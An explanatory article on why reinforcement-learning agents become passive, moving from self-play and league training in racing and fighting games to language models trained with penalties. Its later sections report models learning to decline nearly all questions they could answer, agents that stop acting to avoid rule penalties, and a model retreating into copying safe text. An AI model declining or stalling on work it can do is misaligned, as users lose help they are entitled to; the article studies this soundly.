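In *Agile Flight Emerges from Multi-Agent Competitive Racing*, Pasumarti, Bianchi and Loquercio (2025) trained two drones to race each other through a series of gates. A drone received a reward of 10 for passing a gate while in the lead, 5 for passing it while behind, and 50 for completing a lap first. It lost 2 for a crash that ended its race, 0.1 for each step in contact with an obstacle, and a small amount for turning sharply. No part of the reward was directly for speed.

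The trained agent flew faster against a competitive rival than after the rival had crashed.

| Speed, in metres per second | Rival still racing | Rival crashed |
|---|---|---|
| Peak | 9.9 | 8.7 |
| Average | 5.9 | 5.3 |
| At the final gate | 8.3 | 5.4 |

The gate and lap rewards explain the change. While the rival is still racing, a drone that slows down may get 5 for the last gate of a lap instead of 10 + 50 = 60. Once the rival is out of the race, the drone gets 60 at any speed, as long as it reaches the gate.

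Suppose that flying fast means a 5% chance of crashing before that gate and flying slowly a 1% chance. While the rival is still flying, the fast drone arrives first 80% of the time and the slow one 50%. Flying fast is then worth 0.8 × 60 + 0.15 × 5 − 0.05 × 2 = 48.7, and flying slowly is worth 32.4. After the rival crashes, flying fast is worth 0.95 × 60 − 0.05 × 2 = 56.9 and flying slowly 59.4. The penalty of 2 hardly affects these values. A crash lowers them mainly because the drone loses the rewards it would have collected later.

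Pasumarti and colleagues call the slower flight risk-averse, but an agent that maximizes only its average reward would slow down too. Slowing down is also good play, since the drone has nothing left to gain by flying faster. A researcher who tested this policy only on an empty track would underestimate how aggressively it races against opponents.

### Playing the newest copy, or a pool of old ones

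In current-policy self-play, the newest version of the policy always controls both sides, so the learner meets only one way of playing at a time. If the agent learns to punish early attacks, they disappear from its training games. Later versions may then stop defending against them, and early attacks start to work again.

Agents that train together can also come to depend on each other's habits. In *Superhuman Safe and Agile Racing through Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Geles, Bauersfeld and colleagues (2026) trained four racing drones together, each with its own policy. The four learned to take different lines around the track and almost never collided. When they raced each policy against copies of itself, the drones completed only about 60% of the race on average before crashing. Similarly, if two fighting agents have learned not to attack each other, that behavior may break down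 just as easily when either faces an unfamiliar opponent.

An opponent pool gives the learner more varied opponents. The trainer saves a frozen copy of the policy at regular intervals, draws one copy as the opponent for each episode, and updates only the learner. *Game-Guided Skill Discovery through Self-Play for Playable Agent Control* notes that this keeps the opponent from changing with every update. The paper's method also lets the trainer set how strongly to favour recent copies over old ones.

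In fictitious self-play, the agent trains against opponents drawn equally often from all its past copies. In two-player zero-sum games, the resulting mixture of policies converges to an equilibrium if the agent learns a best response at each stage. A neural network learns only an approximate best response, so in practice a pool of past copies makes cycling less likely but doesn't rule it out.

### Prioritised sampling

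A large pool contains many old copies that the learner already beats almost every time. Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, therefore sampled hard opponents more often. If the learner beats an opponent with probability x, the trainer draws that opponent with a probability proportional to

(1 − x)^p,

where a higher p concentrates training on the hardest opponents. An opponent the learner always beats gets no games. For learners that lose too often to learn much, Vinyals and colleagues used x(1 − x) instead, which favours opponents of similar strength.

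In the payoff table, an agent that always waits beats the blunderer in 90% of games, the builder in 20% and the counter-attacker in 50%. With p = 2, these opponents have weights of 0.01, 0.64 and 0.25, so the agent plays the builder in 71% of its games. That share is well above 1/3, and attacking becomes the better policy.

But an agent that switches to always attacking wins 70%, 60% and 30% of its matches. Prioritised sampling then gives the counter-attacker 66% of the games and the builder only 22%, so waiting becomes better again. The sampling favours whatever the agent currently lacks, which isn't always attack. Here the agent can stop switching between the two strategies only by learning when to attack and when to wait.

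How draws are scored matters if the aim is to end stalemates. With p = 2, an opponent that always plays for a draw and gets one has a weight of 1 if a draw counts as a failure to win, but only 0.25 if it counts as half a win. Gavin and Bronz counted an evader's survival to the time limit as a complete failure for the pursuers, so their pursuers trained often against evaders that lasted that long.

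### Leagues and exploiters

A pool of past selves contains only strategies the agent once used. If the agent has always been passive, its pool is full of passive opponents. A league adds exploiters, separate agents trained to beat the main agent.

The best-known league produced AlphaStar, an agent for the strategy game StarCraft II. In October 2019, DeepMind announced that AlphaStar had reached Grandmaster, the game's highest rank. The league contained one main agent for each of the game's three playable races. Vinyals and colleagues combined three kinds of training.

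- Main agents played 35% of their games in current-policy self-play and 50% against past players chosen by prioritised sampling. In the other 15% they faced past exploiters and old versions of the main agents that they could no longer beat.
- Main exploiters trained to beat the current main agents, and practised against earlier versions when they won too rarely. Once an exploiter beat all three main agents in more than 70% of games, or ran out of time, the trainer added a frozen copy to the league and reset the exploiter.
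- League exploiters trained against all past players, to find weaknesses that the whole league shared.

The twelve agents trained for 44 days and left almost 900 frozen players in the league. AlphaStar reached a higher rating than 99.8% of ranked human players.

An exploiter can make passive play lose. If a main agent never attacks early, an exploiter can neglect its defences, spend everything on its economy and win later with a larger army. The main agent then keeps playing against copies of this exploiter until it learns to attack sooner. But the exploiter must first find this strategy. AlphaStar's exploiters began from a policy that imitated human games, because random exploration would almost never produce the thousands of steps that a new StarCraft strategy requires.

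Leagues don't remove every weakness either. *Reinforcement Learning: From Algorithms To Foundation Models* (2026) reports that league training made agents for a fighting game harder to exploit. Even so, a newly trained exploiter eventually won more than half its games against the agents from every method tested.

### The Minimax Exploiter

Training exploiters is slow, because an exploiter that gets a reward only at the end of a match may need a very long time to find a weakness. Bairamian, Marcotte and colleagues (2024), in *Minimax Exploiter*, sped this up by using the main agent's own value estimates. At each step before the end of a match, the exploiter receives

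R − αγ max Q,

where R is the ordinary reward, max Q is the main agent's estimate for its best action in the next state and α is a small constant. The exploiter therefore gets more reward as soon as it puts the main agent in a position that the main agent's network rates as bad.

Bairamian and colleagues tested the method in For Honor, a commercial game of sword duels. They ran four leagues, each with a different exploiter. The standard exploiter received only +10 for a win and −10 for a loss. An aggressive exploiter also got a bonus for each hit it landed, and a defensive exploiter got a penalty for each hit it took. The fourth league used the Minimax Exploiter. The main agents all had the same win/loss reward, so the leagues differed only in the opponents those agents faced. Each main agent then fought 1,000 duels against each of the others.

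| Main agent trained against | Win rate against the standard league's agent | Against the minimax league's | Against the defensive league's | Against the aggressive league's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard exploiter | – | 20% | 67% | 24% |
| Minimax Exploiter | 80% | – | 70% | 66% |
| Defensive exploiter | 33% | 30% | – | 21% |
| Aggressive exploiter | 76% | 34% | 79% | – |

The main agent that trained against defensive exploiters lost to all the others. Its league produced nine successful exploiters in 24 hours, as many as the aggressive league and more than the standard one, so it didn't lack opponents. It may have learned too little about handling attacks from cautious opponents. However, the table compares only the best of three training runs for each league, and Bairamian and colleagues measured how often the main agents won, not how often they attacked.

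### Blade & Soul: three styles in one pool

Oh and colleagues had already built an opponent pool with different fighting styles in 2019. They gave their three Blade & Soul agents the same basic rewards for winning and for health, but added penalties for time and distance and changed how much each fighter's health counted relative to the other's. The table lists these settings and the results.

| | Aggressive | Balanced | Defensive |
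|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty per step (0.1 seconds) | 0.008 | 0.004 | 0 |
| Weight of own health to opponent's health | 5:5 | 5:5 | 6:4 |
| Penalty for distance from the opponent | 0.002 | 0.0002 | 0 |
| Wins against an agent from ordinary self-play | 59.5% | 63.8% | 63.2% |
| Wins against the other two styles, after training in a separate pool | 64.7% | 72.1% | 56.5% |
| The same, after training in the shared pool | 64.8% | 79.6% | 75.3% |
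| Games won and lost against professionals | 11–1 | 5–7 | 5–5 |

Over a full match of 1,800 steps, the small time penalty adds up to 14.4 for the aggressive agent, more than the 10 it loses for being beaten. With the discount factor of 0.995 that Oh and colleagues used, the whole penalty is worth only 1.6 at the start of the match, which is still enough to favor a quick finish. The 6:4 weighting discourages the defensive agent from trading blows, because the agent gains from an exchange only if it deals more than one and a half times the damage it takes.

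The three agents trained at the same time and shared one opponent pool. Each agent added a copy of itself to the pool about every 10,000 updates. At first, 80% of the opponents came from the most recent copies of the three styles and the rest from older ones. The share of recent copies fell to 10% during training, to stop the agents from forgetting how to beat older opponents. The final agents trained for two weeks, or about four years of play.

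The agent trained by ordinary self-play also had a pool of opponents, but the pool contained only past versions of itself. The agents with the three styles all beat it more often than not. This doesn't show that the shared pool was the reason, because the three agents also had different rewards.

In a second experiment, Oh and colleagues isolated the effect of the pool by training each style twice with the same rewards for about six days, once in the shared pool and once in a pool of its own. They tested both versions against saved copies of the other two styles, taken from the separate pools so that neither version had played against them before. The shared pool raised the defensive agent's win rate by 19 percentage points and the balanced agent's by 7.5, but made no difference to the aggressive agent's.

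They reason that an opponent under constant attack has to fight back, so an aggressive agent sees much the same kind of fight whoever it meets. A defensive agent that trains only against defensive copies may rarely face a determined attack.

Two champions tested the agents before the game's 2018 World Championship, and three other professionals played them at the event. The aggressive agent lost only one game, to one of the testers. The defensive agent won four of five games against one tester but only one of five against the other four players combined. The balanced agent had the best record against the self-play agent but the worst against the professionals.

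Oh and colleagues delayed the agents' actions by 230 milliseconds on average to match human reaction times. Every fighter was a Destroyer, a character class suited to close combat, which may have helped the aggressive agent.

### Big 2: a pool that didn't help

A more varied pool of opponents isn't always better. *Self-Play Reinforcement Learning under Imperfect Information in Big 2* (Patwa, 2026) compared three sets of training opponents in a card game where four players race to get rid of their cards. The agents trained against their current policy, against a mixture that included up to 20 saved copies, or only against Smart, a rule-based player. Patwa repeated the comparison with two learning methods: PPO, which adjusts the policy directly, and Monte Carlo Q, which estimates the value of each action. The table gives the win rate of one trained agent against three copies of each test opponent.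 An average player would win 25%.

| Method and training opponents | Against random play | Against a simple greedy player | Against Smart |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, current policy | 90.1% | 64.8% | 43.5% |
| PPO, pool of past selves | 88.7% | 61.6% | 40.6% |
| PPO, Smart only | 83.9% | 55.4% | 37.8% |
| Monte Carlo Q, current policy | 80.5% | 50.2% | 32.5% |
| Monte Carlo Q, pool of past selves | 75.4% | 44.1% | 28.8% |
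| Monte Carlo Q, Smart only | 77.9% | 46.7% | 29.9% |

Current-policy self-play did best in every column, even against Smart, which some of the other agents had trained to beat. Patwa suggests that games against old copies spent training time on mistakes the agent no longer made. Smart always plays the same way, so agents that trained only against it may have encountered too few kinds of position.

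The lead over the pool is small for PPO, at 2.9 points. Each figure comes from 1,000 games with a single trained agent, so chance alone could easily produce a gap of that size. Patwa advises caution about small differences for this reason. The agents also trained for only 320,000 games, and Patwa expects that a pool might make them more robust with longer training.

The pool agents also learned from fewer moves per game, which could have put them behind even if old opponents were just as instructive. In current-policy self-play, the agent controlled all four players and learned from all their moves. When saved copies took some of the seats, their moves didn't count as training data.

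Gavin and Bronz found the opposite with their drones, after a much longer run of 5 billion simulation steps for each side. Pursuers trained with prioritised sampling caught the best evader 88% of the time, compared with 22.5% for those trained only against the latest evader and 3.5% for those trained against a fixed, rule-based evader. But training length can't be the only reason the two studies differ, since the 2026 Generals.io agent reached superhuman play without a pool.

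Whether self-play helps may depend partly on how much the opponent's strategy matters in the game. *PillagerBench* (2025) tested a language-model agent that played 20 rounds against itself in two Minecraft contests. In the contest where the opponent's strategy matters a lot, the agent went from beating built-in opponents by 3 points to losing by 5.2. In the other, where each side mostly pursues its own objectives, it improved from losing by 8 points to losing by 1.8 after 15 rounds.

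Varied opponents can also make agents more careful. Geles and colleagues ran 64,000 simulated races with four drones each. Some drones had trained alone and didn't react to others. They won the most races, but they also crashed most often and failed to finish most of their races. Drones from a league that included such reckless opponents crashed the least, and their average lap took only 0.03 seconds longer. Geles and colleagues acknowledge that the reckless style might still be better when only first place counts. A designer who wants bolder agents therefore has to add opponents that punish waiting, because variety alone may not make agents bolder.

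### Caution that no opponent pool can remove

If a cautious policy earns at least as much reward as any other policy against each opponent in a pool, it also earns at least as much on average, however often the trainer draws each opponent. Neither prioritised sampling nor a larger pool of the same kinds of opponent can therefore make attack the better choice.

For example, suppose a win gives a reward of +1, a loss −5 and a draw 0, and the agent can always get a draw by waiting. If it wins 50% of fights against one opponent, 65% against a second and 80% against a third, its expected reward for attacking is −2, −1.1 and −0.2 respectively. Waiting gives 0, so the agent should wait against all three and against any mixture of them.

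A new opponent changes this only if the agent can beat it more than 5/6 of the time or can't safely wait against it. Suppose a fourth opponent attacks, and the agent wins only 20% of the time if it keeps retreating but 50% if it fights. Retreating is worth 0.2 − 4 = −3.8 and fighting is worth 0.5 − 2.5 = −2, so the agent should fight. But if it can recognise this opponent, it should still wait against the other three, so an agent can learn to defend itself against aggressive opponents without gaining any reason to start a fight.

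The Blade & Soul results fit this pattern. The defensive agent trained against aggressive opponents in the shared pool and became much better at beating other styles, but its reward still favoured caution and its games still lasted almost the full three minutes on average.

Exploiters with the same reward may not break a truce either. Suppose an exploiter would win 70% of the time by attacking a passive main agent. If a loss scores −5, the attack is worth 0.7 − 1.5 = −0.8, so the exploiter should wait as well. This may be one reason the league in MiniHedgemony didn't prevent passivity. If a loss scores −1 for the exploiter instead, the attack is worth +0.4, so it should attack. A designer can therefore give the exploiters a smaller penalty for losing than the main agent has, much as Bairamian and colleagues gave their exploiters different rewards. The main agent will then have to learn to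 fight back, but its own reward will still discourage it from attacking first.

Changing the opponents is more promising when the reward already favours attack. In *FootsiesGym*, McDonald, Tsang and Kerr (2026) trained agents to play a simple fighting game, with a reward of +10 for a win, −10 for a loss and 0 for a timeout. They compared four training methods, including one that drew opponents from a pool by prioritised sampling. With every method, the agents became less likely to attack an opponent that stood still as training went on, and many of those matches ended in a timeout. The agents trained with the pool beat all the others in direct matches but had the same habit.

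This is passivity in the strict sense, because an opponent that never attacks can't win and the agent gives up a reward of 10 for each timeout. McDonald and colleagues suggest that the reactive style may be harder to exploit, which would help against skilled opponents but not against this one. The skilled agents in the pool probably seldom stood still, so the learners had little reason to practise attacking an opponent that does. Adding a stationary opponent to the pool, and counting timeouts against it as failures, would test whether training against such an opponent is enough to make the agents attack it.

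## The same effect in language models trained with penalties

Developers also train language models with reinforcement learning, and a model can often decline a question or task, much as a fighter can decline a fight. If declining earns 0 and a mistake earns a negative reward, the engagement threshold applies, with "I don't know" in place of the draw.

### When a model should say "I don't know"

Suppose a correct answer earns +1, a wrong answer −λ and "I don't know" 0. By the formula for the engagement threshold, a model should answer only if its chance of being right is above λ/(1 + λ), which is 1/2 for a penalty of 1 and 3/4 for a penalty of 3. A model with a 60% chance of being right should therefore answer when the penalty is 1, for an expected reward of 0.6 − 0.4 = +0.2, and say "I don't know" when the penalty is 3, because answering would earn an expected 0.6 − 1.2 = −0.6.

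Many tests give 0 for both a wrong answer and "I don't know". The threshold is then 0, so any guess with some chance of being right is better than declining. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that this kind of scoring is one reason models state falsehoods with confidence, and recommends penalising errors and stating the penalty. The sumo wrestlers had the same incentive as the guessing model, because they received the same penalty for a draw as for a loss.

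Designers can also move the threshold by changing the reward for declining. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility* (Jha, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) keeps the rewards for correct and wrong answers at +1 and −1 and varies the reward r for "I don't know", which puts the threshold at (1 + r)/2. *TIAR* (2026) notes that an earlier method with rewards of +1, −1 and 0 fixes the threshold at 1/2, however hard the questions are.

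### Training with three rewards

In *Honesty over Accuracy*, Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025) trained a small language model on logic puzzles in which some characters always lie and the others always tell the truth. They repeated the training with six different penalties for a wrong answer. The table shows five of them.

| Penalty for a wrong answer | Answer only if the chance of being right is above | Accuracy on the puzzles answered |
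|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 84% |
| 1 | 50% | 95% |
| 2 | 67% | 97% |
| 10 | 91% | over 99% |
| 20 | 95% | the model answered none |

With moderate penalties, the models learned to decline selectively, skipping 5–10% of the easy puzzles and 60–95% of the hard ones. The model trained with a penalty of 20 declined everything, which scores 0. When Mohamadi and colleagues applied the same penalty of 20 to the model trained with a penalty of 10, it averaged +0.56. The first model was therefore passive in the strict sense, because a much better policy was available under its own reward and training didn't find it.

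The model with a penalty of 10 nearly had the same problem. About 80 steps into training, it was declining 97% of the easy puzzles, but by step 300 it was declining only 10%. Each step used about 2,000 responses, two thirds of them to easy puzzles, so even at the worst point the model may have attempted around 40 easy puzzles per step. That was apparently enough for it to learn that answering them increased its reward.

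The trade-off was less favourable in competition mathematics. Raising the training penalty from 0 to 10 cut wrong answers from 11.4% to 2.75%, but correct answers also fell, from about 89% to 63%. Whether that is too cautious depends on how serious an error is. If each wrong answer loses 10 points and each correct one earns 1, the model trained with the penalty averages 0.63 − 0.275 = +0.35 per question, and the model trained without it averages 0.886 − 1.14 = −0.25. If a wrong answer loses only 1 point, the model trained without the penalty scores higher.

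Stating the penalty in the prompt had far less effect than training with it. Mohamadi and colleagues told 11 leading models of the time that they would lose up to 100 points for a wrong answer. The models typically declined less than 1% of questions and got more than 10% wrong. A model that gets 10% wrong with a penalty of 100 averages about 0.9 − 10 = −9.1 points per question, while declining every question would earn 0.

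### How a model stops answering questions it knows

*Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient and the KL Anchor* (Che, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) explains how a model can come to decline every question. Suppose a correct answer scores +1, a wrong answer −3 and declining 0, and the model is right 95% of the time on half the questions and 10% of the time on the other half. Answering then averages +0.80 on the first half and −2.60 on the second, or −0.90 overall. The best policy is to answer only the first half, which averages +0.40 overall. But if the same part of the network controls whether the model answers either kind of question, training may first make it less likely to answer both kinds, since that also raises the average score.

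Once a model has almost stopped answering, this is hard to reverse because the model hardly responds to rewards. If it answers with probability a, a small change in its tendency to answer changes a by an amount proportional to a(1 − a). This factor is 0.25 when a is 0.5 but only about 0.001 when a is 0.001. Developers often add a penalty for moving far from the original model, which should pull the model back towards answering, but Che and colleagues proved that this pull shrinks by the same factor.

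The experimenters tested this on a model with 1.5 billion parameters, using 500 general-knowledge questions it could usually answer. Within ten training steps, its median probability of answering fell from 1.000 to at most 0.008 in all three runs. When they made it answer, it was still right 94–97% of the time. In a control, they removed the reward signal from the hard questions in the training mixture, and the median stayed at 1.000. The reward signal from the hard questions had therefore caused the model to decline the easy ones.

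The average reward rises towards 0 during such a collapse, so a developer who looks only at the reward curve would see steady improvement. The collapse isn't always permanent. In a single training run, a larger model stopped answering by step 10 and recovered more than 6,000 steps later. Che and colleagues also chose a mixture of questions on which answering everything loses reward on average, and they required the model's first word to show whether it was answering or declining. Models that can decline in any wording may behave differently.

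The training method can also change the effective penalty. A common method, GRPO, samples a group of responses to each question, subtracts the group's average reward from each response's reward, and divides the result by the spread of the group's rewards. If one response in a group of eight answers and the other seven decline, the rescaled reward for answering is +2.65 if the answer is right and −2.65 if it is wrong, whether the penalty is 1 or 10. When answers are this rare, the model learns to answer if its chance of being right is above 1/2, whatever penalty the designer chose. Mohamadi and colleagues used a version without this rescaling.

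Che and colleagues propose making the model answer every question during training and report its confidence. It earns reward for being right and for reporting accurate confidence, and the developer applies the threshold only after training. Because the model never stops answering, it keeps getting evidence about its answers. In the smaller model, this raised the share of questions answered from 47% to about 80%, and accuracy from 43% to 69%. But when Mohamadi and colleagues compared training with three rewards to a method similar to Che's on the mathematics problems, training with three rewards scored higher whenever errors carried a penalty. So training with three rewards can cause the collapse, but doesn't always.

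*Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues, 2026) tests two approaches. One uses reinforcement learning to train a model to decline questions, and the other leaves the model unchanged and trains a separate selector to choose which answers to release. The reinforcement learning used only 504 questions and brought no consistent gain. On one set of trivia questions, the selector released 30.9% of the answers, and 14.5% of those were wrong. A simpler filter released 20.2%, and 23.0% of those were wrong. On a second set, the selector still scored below 0, so a model that declined every question would have scored higher, even though it would have looked passive.

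### Penalising what an agent does along the way

Language models also work as agents that run commands or make phone calls. In *RLVP*, Li and Shi (2026) wanted such agents to follow rules that aren't part of how task success is judged, such as not calling outside business hours. An agent rewarded only for success has no reason to follow these rules and may succeed more often by breaking them.

The method keeps the reward for success and adds a second signal for individual actions. A program checks each action against fixed rules, penalises violations and gives credit for required steps, such as reading a file before changing it. The method rescales the two signals separately so that neither outweighs the other.

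Li and Shi tested the effect of a penalty alone by training a 30-billion-parameter model to write computer-checked proofs, penalising invalid steps but giving no reward for valid steps or finished proofs. Success fell to about zero in all three runs, which differed only in random seed. Under this reward a finished proof is worth no more than doing nothing, so the engagement threshold is 1, and the agent should act only if it is certain to make no errors. When they added credit for progress but still gave no reward for finished proofs, two runs collapsed and the third reached full success.

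Penalties worked much better when combined with a reward for success. Li and Shi compared their method with training on success alone, using five runs of each on TerminalBench, a set of tasks that agents solve by typing commands.

| | With penalties | Success reward only |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks solved | 9.7% | 12.2% |
| Violations per task | 0.66 | 3.71 |
| Productive actions per task | about 13 | about 4 |

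The difference in tasks solved is within the variation between runs. The penalized agent made less than a fifth as many violations without becoming passive, since it took about three times as many productive actions. But neither agent solved many tasks, so this comparison doesn't show how the penalties would affect the number of tasks a more capable agent solves. In simpler simulated tasks, agents trained with penalties had high success rates and almost no violations.

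Li and Shi draw four rules from these experiments.

- Penalise specific actions that a program can check, not a lack of progress. An agent can avoid every unproductive step by taking no steps.
- Keep the reward for success as the main reason to act.
- Give credit for the permitted alternative to each penalised action.
- Make sure that the agent tries the permitted action early in training, if necessary by showing it examples, and that it can't earn the credit by a trick.

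The second rule doesn't guarantee that the agent will act. Suppose finishing a task earns a reward of 1, each violation subtracts 0.1, and an attempt involves three violations on average. If the designer adds these together, an attempt is worthwhile only when the chance of success is above 30%. An agent early in training may succeed much less often than that, which is one reason to show it how to avoid the violations.

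### Penalties that taught a model to copy safe text

In *RLNVR*, Krishnan and Evans (2025) describe a model that responded to penalties by writing safe text instead of declining. They trained the 0.5-billion-parameter model to write social media posts about news articles. A post earned more reward the more it resembled past posts with many likes, replies and reposts.

In Krishnan and Evans's first run of 347 steps, the model wrote varied posts for about 80 steps. After step 100, all eight of its posts for an article were identical and contained little more than the title and a link. Krishnan and Evans suggest that the model treated the lack of any training signal as safe. A simpler explanation is that the training method learns from differences between posts in a group, so eight identical posts gave the model nothing to learn from. This explains why the model kept writing such posts, but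 not why it started.

Krishnan and Evans then added penalties for posts that were too similar or repetitive, on top of a penalty of 0.2–0.3 for copying the prompt. The model began to repeat its own instructions. They concluded that copying familiar text was the safest choice because any creative post risked several penalties at once, which could add up to more than the penalty for copying.

The reported penalty sizes are inconsistent. In the account, positive rewards range from 0.1 to 0.8 and the harmful penalties total as much as 0.85, although the listed items add up to between 0.85 and 1.0. The developers reportedly fixed the problem by cutting the maximum total from 2.8 to 0.85, so 0.85 is both the harmful total and the repaired one. Their own rule limits the total to half of a typical positive reward. Even for a reward of 0.8, that limit would be 0.4, less than half of 0.85.

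The size of the penalties matters a great deal. Suppose a creative post earns 0.4 if it avoids them and a safe post always earns 0.1. If the penalties total 0.85, the creative post is better on average as long as its chance of triggering them is below 0.3/0.85, or 35%. If they total 2.8, that chance must be below 11%. The experiment doesn't show how much reducing the penalties helped, because the developers also reworded the instructions that the model had been repeating.

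### Draws when language models play each other

Language models can also train by self-play. *GameSmith* uses a language model to write new two-player games and then trains other models on them, mainly to improve their general reasoning. A win earns +1, a loss −1 and a draw 0, so the rewards include no added penalty that would favour caution.

On the new games, the draw rate stayed between about 3% and 15% for all four models tested. On three older, hand-written games, including tic-tac-toe, it rose from 7–13% at the start of training to 25–31% at the end. The same learning method produced a final draw rate of 11–15% on the new games, so much of the difference came from the choice of games. The rise doesn't necessarily mean that the models became more passive, since tic-tac-toe always ends in a draw when neither player makes a mistake.

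Draws still provided a training signal. The method scores each result relative to the expected result, so if the first player usually wins and has an expected result of +0.3, a draw counts as −0.3 for that player. A group of games that all end the same way gives less information, but only 4–13% of groups did so in the runs with *GameSmith*'s own learning method. Self-play on the new games improved all four models' average scores on reasoning tests by 0.3 to 2.8 points. The models trained on the older games also improved, by 0.2 to 1.9 points, although they drew much more often.

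The new games had few draws partly because the developers screened them. In one kind of game, players trade goods, and the one whose holdings gain more value wins. According to the instructions for designing these games, rational players may never trade, which would make every match a draw. The developers therefore had two simple programs play each game, and accepted it only if the programs traded and at least a quarter of their matches had a winner. But those programs trade to increase the value of their own holdings, whereas the models are rewarded for gaining more than the opponent. No trade can improve both players' chances of winning, so a game can pass the test and still give skilled players good reason not to trade.

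### Limits of the comparison with games

A boxer who never attacks is usually failing, but developers often want a language model to decline. A declined question can also be passed to another model or a person. Mohamadi and colleagues gave each logic puzzle first to the model trained with a penalty of 10, and whenever a model declined, they passed the puzzle to the model with the next smaller penalty. This solved 88% of the puzzles with an average of 2.2 queries, compared with 84% for the model that declined least often when used alone. Declining was therefore more useful than its training reward of 0 implied.

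Most of these tasks also have no opponent, so nothing can learn to exploit a cautious model or settle into a truce with it. Changing the mixture of questions is the nearest equivalent to changing the opponents, and the control experiment by Che and colleagues suggests that it can matter just as much.

A model that stops acting under a penalty hasn't necessarily learned the value behind it, because an agent that does nothing breaks no rules. In Li and Shi's simulations of airline customer service, general rules such as confirming before acting led the agent to avoid risky actions altogether. More specific rules from the airline's policy prevented this. But agents trained with them did no better on average than agents rewarded only for success, because the rules covered which changes to a booking were allowed, not which one the customer wanted.
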